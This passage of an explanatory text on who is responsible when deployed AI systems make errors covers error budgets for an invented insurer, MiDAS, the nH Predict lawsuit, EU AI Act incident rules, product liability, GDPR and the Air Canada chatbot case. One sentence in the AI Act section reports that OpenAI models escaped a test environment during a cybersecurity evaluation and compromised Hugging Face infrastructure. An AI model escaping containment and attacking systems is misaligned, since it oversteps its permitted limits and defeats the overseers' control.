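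But the insurer could foresee some 3,000 errors a month without knowing which claims they would affect, and it chose to use the system anyway. That seems enough to make it responsible for finding and correcting errors. It may not be enough to blame any individual employee for the denial, so part of Matthias's argument may still hold.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), treating responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as demanding an explanation, judging what an action reveals about whoever did it, and imposing consequences. People can use some of these practices even when nobody had full control, and Tigard thinks some could extend to machines. On this view, the patient can ask the insurer to explain the denial and correct it, whether or not an employee deserves blame.

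Matthias and Tigard disagree about whether responsibility requires control over the particular outcome. If Matthias is right, the insurer should not expect to find a culprit for every error, and should decide in advance who will compensate the claimant. If Tigard is right, it should decide who has to answer to the claimant. The insurer can do both without settling the dispute. Tigard's argument shows that somebody could be answerable for the forty-first denial, but the insurer still has to choose that person and give them the authority to act.

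### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes an organisation blames the wrong person for an error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automated systems had limited what the operators could understand and do.

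The insurer's reviewers are in a similar position. A hurried reviewer may look up the clinic in the faulty database and uphold the denial. If a newspaper reports the case, the insurer may blame human error and send the reviewer for training. This is unfair to the reviewer and ends the investigation before anyone has corrected the database.

But not everyone who is blamed is in a moral crumple zone. The Waymo agent in Michigan had real influence on what the car did when they wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals. It is fair to hold the agent responsible for that answer, but someone else designed a system in which a single wrong answer could let the car proceed. Before the insurer blames a reviewer, it should therefore check what information and how much time the reviewer had, and whether they could have refused to decide.

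### Named owners, on-call duty and the off switch

The usual remedy for unclear responsibility is to write down who does what. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends doing this before a system goes into use rather than after an incident. It proposes a matrix with an owner for each of nine tasks, from model design and data stewardship to incident response and redress for users.

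A list of tasks can still miss failures that fall between them. The insurer could add a list of the kinds of failure it expects:

| Kind of failure | Owner | Authority the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clinic match | Head of provider data | Correct entries and pause out-of-network denials |
| Outdated policy rule | Head of benefits | Change the rule and reopen past denials |
| Model errors on rare treatments | Head of the model team | Send all such claims to reviewers |
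| Anything else | Chief claims officer | Assign an owner within a week |

The last row is probably the most important, because many failures will be of a kind nobody expected, like most of the early failures in Wu's personal assistant.

Naming an owner in a table does little if that person lacks time or expertise. *HAIF* points out that companies adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, but checking its work takes the same skills. An owner without real authority could also become another crumple zone. The insurer can test the arrangement by planting a wrong clinic entry in a copy of the system, sending the appeals office a few of the resulting denials, and measuring how long someone takes to correct the entry.

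On-call duty makes a particular person responsible for responding to alerts at any hour. Software companies use it to deal with crashes quickly. It works less well for mistaken denials, because they trigger no alert. The insurer would have to create one, for example by notifying the person on call whenever the appeals office overturns three denials from the same clinic within a month. That rule would have drawn attention to the database entry long before the fortieth reversal.

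Some failures are serious enough that the owner should be able to switch the system off. But the insurer's 12 reviewers can handle only 9,600 claims a month, so a complete shutdown would leave more than 90,000 claims a month undecided, and few managers would order one. A switch that stops only automatic denials for out-of-network treatment is much more practical. The insurer should also decide in advance when to use it, since an owner whose bonus depends on fast processing has a reason to wait.

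### An error budget for the insurer

Owners also need to know how many errors are too many. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by engineers at Google, describes a method called an error budget. If a service aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully, the remaining 0.1% is its budget. Developers can release new features until the budget is used up, and then they stop releasing and work on reliability. Because the rule is set in advance, developers and operators don't have to argue after every failure about whether to keep releasing.

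Google can count most failed requests automatically, but the insurer has to estimate its mistaken denials through an audit. Suppose the insurer denies 10,000 of its 100,000 claims a month and sets a budget of 1,000 mistaken denials. Auditors check 1,000 randomly chosen denials and find 150 mistakes:

estimated mistaken denials = 10,000 × 150/1,000 = 1,500

The 95% confidence interval is about 1,280 to 1,720, so the insurer has almost certainly exceeded its budget. At 15 minutes per claim, the audit takes 250 hours, which is less than a month's work for two people.

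Appeals would reveal far fewer errors. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, customers appealed just under 0.2% of denied in-network claims that year. If claimants appeal 0.2% of the insurer's 1,500 mistaken denials, only three errors come to light. An insurer that relied on appeals would count only those three against its budget of 1,000 errors. Even if mistaken denials doubled, the rise from three such appeals to six would be hard to distinguish from chance, because six or more would occur in about one month in twelve without any increase in errors.

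At Google, exceeding the budget halts new releases. That would not help the insurer much, because the faulty database entries cause wrong denials even when the software stays the same. Suppose 60 of the 150 mistakes in the audit were wrong out-of-network denials, or about 600 a month. The owner could send all out-of-network denials, say 2,000 a month, to the reviewers, who already have 7,250 flagged claims and could barely handle the extra work. If they corrected 60% of the 600 mistakes, 1,140 mistaken denials would remain, still over budget. Correcting the database entries could prevent all 600 and reduce the total to 900. The budget therefore gives the owner a strong argument for correcting the entries.

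A budget also has risks. Managers may start to treat 1,000 mistaken denials as acceptable, although each one affects a patient. They could meet the target by paying doubtful claims, so the insurer also needs a budget for mistaken payments. Most of the permitted errors could fall on patients with rare conditions or urgent needs, which is a reason to set separate and much smaller budgets for those groups. And a budget won't restrain the managers who have to meet it if they can also raise it.

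### Michigan's false fraud findings

If an organisation has no working arrangement of this kind, the person affected by an error has to deal with it by default. That person has the strongest reason to correct the error but usually the least power to do so.

Tens of thousands of people in Michigan had to deal with such errors after the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the state acknowledged that MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015, had worked without human supervision, and had an error rate as high as 93%.

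The agency gave a lower figure for another set of cases. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases reviewed so far that year and confirmed the rest. The 93% probably refers to cases that the computer decided alone. Even at the lower rate, about 13,300 of the 28,000 findings would be wrong. The agency intended to review all of these cases, so its figure should not depend on who had complained.

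Correcting the records did not fully compensate the people accused, some of whom had lost wages or other assets. According to the radio network Michigan Public (2022), they sued in 2015, and the state resisted paying compensation until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in the summer of 2022. That October, the Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. The Court of Claims approved it in January 2024, more than ten years after the first accusations.

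The settlement covered only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015. The lawyers listed about 8,100 eligible people, roughly a fifth of the 40,000 people accused. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 plaintiffs will get back more than the agency wrongly took. If 3,000 people share the money, they will receive at most $6,700 each on average. Some of the other accused people may have committed fraud or never lost any money, but anyone who lost money before the cut-off date got nothing from this settlement.

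### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns similar questions, but no court has yet decided them. Patients and their families sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with about six million others in a database. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relied on these estimates instead of doctors' judgement and so stopped paying for care too early.

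The company denies this in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. The table compares the two sides' positions with what the court has done so far:

| Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's position | The court so far |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions | Denies it and says that the program does not make coverage decisions | Left the question for later |
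| Staff had to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length or face discipline | Denies it | Ordered the company to hand over records on the evaluation and discipline of care coordinators |
| The program has a 90% error rate, and the company knows it | Denies it | No finding |

The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth agrees it paid for his nursing-home care from 1 to 20 July 2022. According to the complaint, the company then stopped paying, although he was still learning to put weight on his leg, and rejected his appeal. The family says it paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until his death a year later, about $150,000 in total. If the denial was a mistake, the family bore almost all of its cost.

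Winning an appeal may restore coverage only briefly. Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says that an outside reviewer restored her coverage on 27 September 2023, but that the day before, UnitedHealth had sent a new denial for the following period. Both sides agree that such reviewers can reinstate benefits in individual cases. The plaintiffs say the reviewers cannot order the company to change how it uses nH Predict, but UnitedHealth disputes this. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers are in much the same position as the invented insurer's appeals staff.

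According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026), the court had dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the design of nH Predict and the company's internal AI review board, though not the source code. These documents may show who was responsible for checking the program. This is a very large case of many hands, since UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in notices ending coverage.

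The order also cites a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and the services of its developer, naviHealth. The increase is a good reason to examine the denials, but it does not show how many were wrong. Some of the plaintiffs' denials may not have involved nH Predict, because they concern inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, and the evidence before the court indicates that naviHealth does not use the program there.

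The court has not yet allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all affected patients. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), they must ask for permission by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The 90% "error rate" that has spread widely on social media is the share of contested denials that were reversed, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. It does not describe all of UnitedHealth's denials, because people who appeal are not a random sample.

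Suppose the invented insurer makes 10,000 denials in a month, of which 1,500 are wrong, and that people are much more likely to contest a wrong denial than a correct one:

| | Denials | Share appealed | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
| Correct | 8,500 | 0.2% | 17 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.7% | 167 |

If the appeals office decides every case correctly, it reverses 150 of 167 denials, or 90%, even though only 15% of all denials were wrong. The reversal rate can also understate the error rate, since an appeals office that consults the same faulty database will uphold many wrong denials.

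Appeals can also succeed because of new information, as some against Cigna may have, or because the insurer does not contest them. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually does not contest appeals that reach a judge, to avoid a ruling on its methods. If so, those appeals would succeed whether or not the denials were wrong, which weakens the plaintiffs' use of the 90% figure.

The complaint's other well-known number, that only 0.2% of patients appeal, comes from KFF's report on 2021 marketplace plans, in which insurers upheld 59% of the denials that customers appealed. The plaintiffs, however, are patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance for older people. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment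 in advance, and that insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. In marketplace plans, insurers reversed only about a third of appealed denials in 2024, according to KFF. Part of the difference may arise because the marketplace figures cover bills for treatment that patients had already received, not requests for advance approval.

The Medicare Advantage figures barely constrain the true error rate. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the 11.5% of refusals that were appealed, or 9.3% of all refusals. If every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, the error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if none of the unappealed refusals were wrong, to 97.8%, if all of them were. The true figure is presumably well inside this range, but it can't be determined from appeals data.

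Appeals are more useful for finding causes. Forty reversals from one clinic are a clear reason to check that clinic's database entry, even though they do not show how many other denials are wrong. The insurer could record the cause of each reversal and send it to the person responsible for that kind of failure. To estimate how many mistakes nobody contests, it would also have to audit denials that nobody appealed. In the example above, 1,350 of the 9,833 uncontested denials are wrong, so a random sample of 500 of them would contain about 69 mistakes.

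## What does the law require when a deployed system errs?

The law rarely requires an insurer to audit the denials that nobody contests or to give someone the authority to correct the clinic's database entry, though a careful insurer would do both. The European Union has written detailed duties concerning AI systems that make mistakes, but in 2026 it postponed most of them. For most errors, in Europe and elsewhere, the law mainly determines who has to pay once somebody complains.

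### What the EU's AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices. Others are used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. When it drafted the law, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements (European Commission, 2025). The Act covers any provider that sells in the EU, even one based elsewhere (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

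Article 9 is the part of the EU AI Act that deals most directly with residual errors. The provider of a high-risk system has to identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them, and make sure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It must repeat this throughout the system's life, taking into account what it learns once the system is in use. The Act sets no acceptable error rate. As under the medical-device standard ISO 14971, the provider makes the judgement itself and has to be able to defend it.

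Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 obliges the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The appeals staff who could not edit the clinic's entry would lack that authority. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, although the evidence on human review suggests they may miss many.

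After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. The deployer must monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and suspend use if the risk is serious. The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73. The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text of July 2026. They run from the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

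| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a rights violation or similar breach spread across several countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and take corrective action, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This could delay a repair slightly, but the delay seems worth it in most cases because engineers who fix a fault at once often destroy the evidence of how it arose.

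### Which of these duties apply in December 2026?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Articles 9, 14 and 26, partly because the technical standards were late. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

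It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply. They belong to a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, gives that date, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says that incident reporting starts in December 2027 and August 2028, together with the other high-risk duties.

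The later dates probably apply in practice. The rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is currently unclear which systems Articles 72 and 73 cover. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules begin, including any sold today, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2027. Still, a cautious provider would report a serious incident now.

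The exemption has no end date for private companies, whereas systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. New copies of an old model also qualify, as long as the design stays the same. An insurer could buy a system in November 2027 and use it for years without most of these duties applying. This gives providers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including some that would reduce errors. Correcting a single database entry, however, would hardly count as a significant change in design.

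Some parts of the Act already apply. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and since August 2026 chatbots have had to disclose that they are machines. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed this to European regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

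### When is an incident serious?

The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover many errors, so the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit it to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". For example, a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity would qualify, but one that misreads a single candidate's CV would not.

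The draft treats misclassifications and sharp drops in accuracy as possible incidents, but they are reportable only if they cause one of the listed harms. An indirect cause is enough, as when a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses an illness. But the draft excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by the system's users. A provider could be tempted to use this exclusion by blaming the reviewer, who would then be in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

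A deployer that identifies a serious incident would have 24 hours to tell the provider. If the provider did not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would have to take over the provider's reporting duties. This rule is useful because, without it, no one might be responsible for an error when the provider doesn't respond.

Under the AI Act, companies that already report incidents under equivalent laws have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance applies this to many financial firms, and AI in medical devices is treated similarly. Cars are outside Article 73 altogether because they have their own safety rules. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's threshold for seriousness as vague and questions whether authorities will apply it uniformly. The Commission's examples help, but "large scale" still has no numerical threshold.

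### Compensation for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. National laws based on the directive apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Products marketed earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software.

The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider how the product may change as it learns.

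Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. That defence suits products that stay the same after sale better than software that is updated every week. Under the new directive, the defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a program that recommends drug doses is safe when a hospital buys it, but an update a year later makes it recommend ten times the right dose. The manufacturer is liable for the resulting injuries.

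The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. This is difficult without access to the manufacturer's records, so the directive helps in several ways:

- If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
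- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Under these rules, a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could also help a claimant prove a defect.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a patient whose only loss is an unpaid physiotherapy bill cannot claim under it. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped such people by making it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

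### When a supplier's score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is more useful to that patient. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data face stricter limits, so a health insurer would generally need explicit consent or a specific law.

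A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a supplier calculate a score and a customer formally make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

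The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also noted that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to. In a related judgment of February 2025, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand a meaningful explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result.

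Under the SCHUFA ruling, if the supplier's software labels a claim "out of network" and the insurer nearly always denies such claims, the label may count as the supplier's own decision about the patient. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA scored a person, whereas the software matches a clinic. Whether or not the label counts, an automatic denial is a decision by the insurer. Article 22 would probably still apply if a reviewer merely clicked to confirm the denial, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, because European data protection authorities expect human involvement to be meaningful.

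Article 22 is a limited way to correct errors. The patient has to object, and the insurer then has to reconsider one decision. Even if the insurer pays the claim, the faulty entry can stay in the database.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian case concerns wrong advice from a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, looked for flights on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

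The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

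In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The Air Canada chatbot ruling became famous, but it binds no other court or tribunal. The tribunal that issued it handles small claims of up to C$5,000, mostly online and without lawyers. Air Canada also submitted little evidence about how the chatbot worked or what it had done to keep the answers accurate, so a company with better evidence might do better. Other courts are still likely to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say, since companies have long been responsible for what they publish on their own websites. The ruling did not require Air Canada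 to look for other customers who had received the same advice.

### The United States regulates by sector

No general federal law in the United States requires a company to report or correct an AI system's errors. A company's duties depend on what the system does. A vehicle manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the defect free of charge, which is why Waymo's software faults led to public recalls. A 2021 NHTSA order, amended in 2025, also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, the most serious within five days.

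A medical-device manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline falls to five working days if a fault requires urgent action to protect public health. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent duty to report near misses, though a near miss often reveals the same fault as an accident.

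States have added some rules of their own:

- California's law on AI in health insurance took effect in January 2025. It requires a doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, and requires insurers to review their AI tools periodically for accuracy.
- Another California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
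- A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans certain intentional abuses of AI, such as systems designed to discriminate unlawfully. An unintended error would not normally break that ban.
- An Illinois law that took effect the same month forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to report discrimination by high-risk systems to the state's attorney general. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before its duties had begun. None of these laws creates a general duty to find and report wrong decisions. California's insurance law comes closest, but its requirement for a doctor's decision on medical necessity would not help the clinic, whose denials arose because the system misidentified it.

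### Who has to deal with the forty-first denial?

If the invented insurer operated in the EU, its claims system would probably not be high-risk, even after the postponed rules begin. The list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but does not mention the handling of private claims. The system could be high-risk if the insurer used it to decide on healthcare benefits for a public authority. In the United States, no federal AI law covers the system, though ordinary insurance law does.

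| Task | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | No specific duty under the AI Act. In practice, the patient | No general duty. In practice, the patient |
| Report it to an authority | Nobody | Nobody |
| Correct the decision | The insurer, if the patient contests it | The insurer, if the patient appeals successfully |
| Repair the database entry | No specific duty under the AI Act | No general duty |
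| Pay for the treatment | The insurer, under the policy | The insurer, under the policy |

The insurer can't avoid paying by blaming its supplier, because its contract with the patient promised cover. Its contract with the supplier determines whether it can recover the money. An insurance regulator could order changes if it found a pattern, but someone would first have to report forty scattered denials to it.

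American patients also face limits on what they can recover. If the insurance comes from a private employer, federal law generally lets a patient sue for the unpaid benefit but not for the harm the delay caused. Independent external review, which helped the Cigna patient, mainly covers medical judgements, so a dispute over whether a clinic belongs to the network may not qualify.

Suppose the insurer works for a public authority, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, and the patient's knee is permanently impaired because the physiotherapy never took place. The draft guidance counts such an impairment as serious harm to health. If the denial probably caused it, the provider would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning about it. The provider would not have to report the cases of the other forty patients, who were affected by the same software error but recovered, because the duty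 depends on the harm, even though those cases can be just as informative about the fault.

### Which errors fall below every threshold?

Errors that cost each person a little money are the largest group. The insurer in the earlier audit made about 1,500 mistaken denials a month. If each was worth $300, claimants would lose $450,000 a month, yet no single denial would count as a serious incident. Mistaken payments are even less visible to regulators, although other customers may pay for them through higher premiums.

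Many errors in general-purpose assistants also fall outside the reporting rules. Anthropic's routing fault worsened answers for many people during part of a month, but it caused no known harm of the kind the AI Act lists. Robotaxis that delay an ambulance without hitting anything do not appear in crash reports, and a recall is compulsory only for a safety defect.

Silent failures can go unreported even when the harm is severe, because the reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that never connects a patient's injury with its software never has to report it. Article 72 should make this less common by requiring providers to look for problems. Without that duty, a company that monitored its system carefully would take on more reporting work than one that did not.

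### Should companies have to report more?

One reason to require more reports is that regulators can combine information that no single company has. Suppose the supplier sells its matching software to ten insurers, and each overturns four denials from the same clinic. No insurer has much reason to suspect the software, but an authority that received all forty cases would. Shared reports also let companies learn from each other's mistakes before repeating them. The Commission lists early warning as the first aim of incident reporting.

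The main objection is that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. If the invented insurer reported each of its 3,000 monthly errors, it would file 36,000 reports a year. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take 12,000 hours, or about seven officials working full-time for a single insurer. The Commission's draft similarly justifies its narrow definition of a serious incident as a way to filter out cases that require no action from the authorities.

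Companies also bear costs. The European Union justified delaying the high-risk rules partly by citing the risk that implementation costs would rise significantly, especially while standards were missing. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) goes further, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only provided more time. Heavy duties could lead a small provider to leave the market, or an insurer to keep an older process that makes more mistakes but is less regulated.

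These objections are strong against a duty to report every error and much weaker against a duty to report totals. The insurer could audit 1,000 random denials each quarter and publish the estimated error rate, with separate figures for important subsets. At 15 minutes per claim, this would take 1,000 hours a year and produce four reports instead of 36,000. It would also count errors nobody had contested. A second rule could require a company to report whenever it finds one cause behind many wrong decisions, such as the clinic's database entry, and to reopen the affected cases.

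Audited totals would still need an outside check, because a company that publishes its own error rate has an interest in a low one. Regulators could re-examine a small sample of the audited claims. They would also need to set the threshold for "many" carefully, because if ten wrong decisions with a shared cause trigger a report, a company may stop looking after finding nine.
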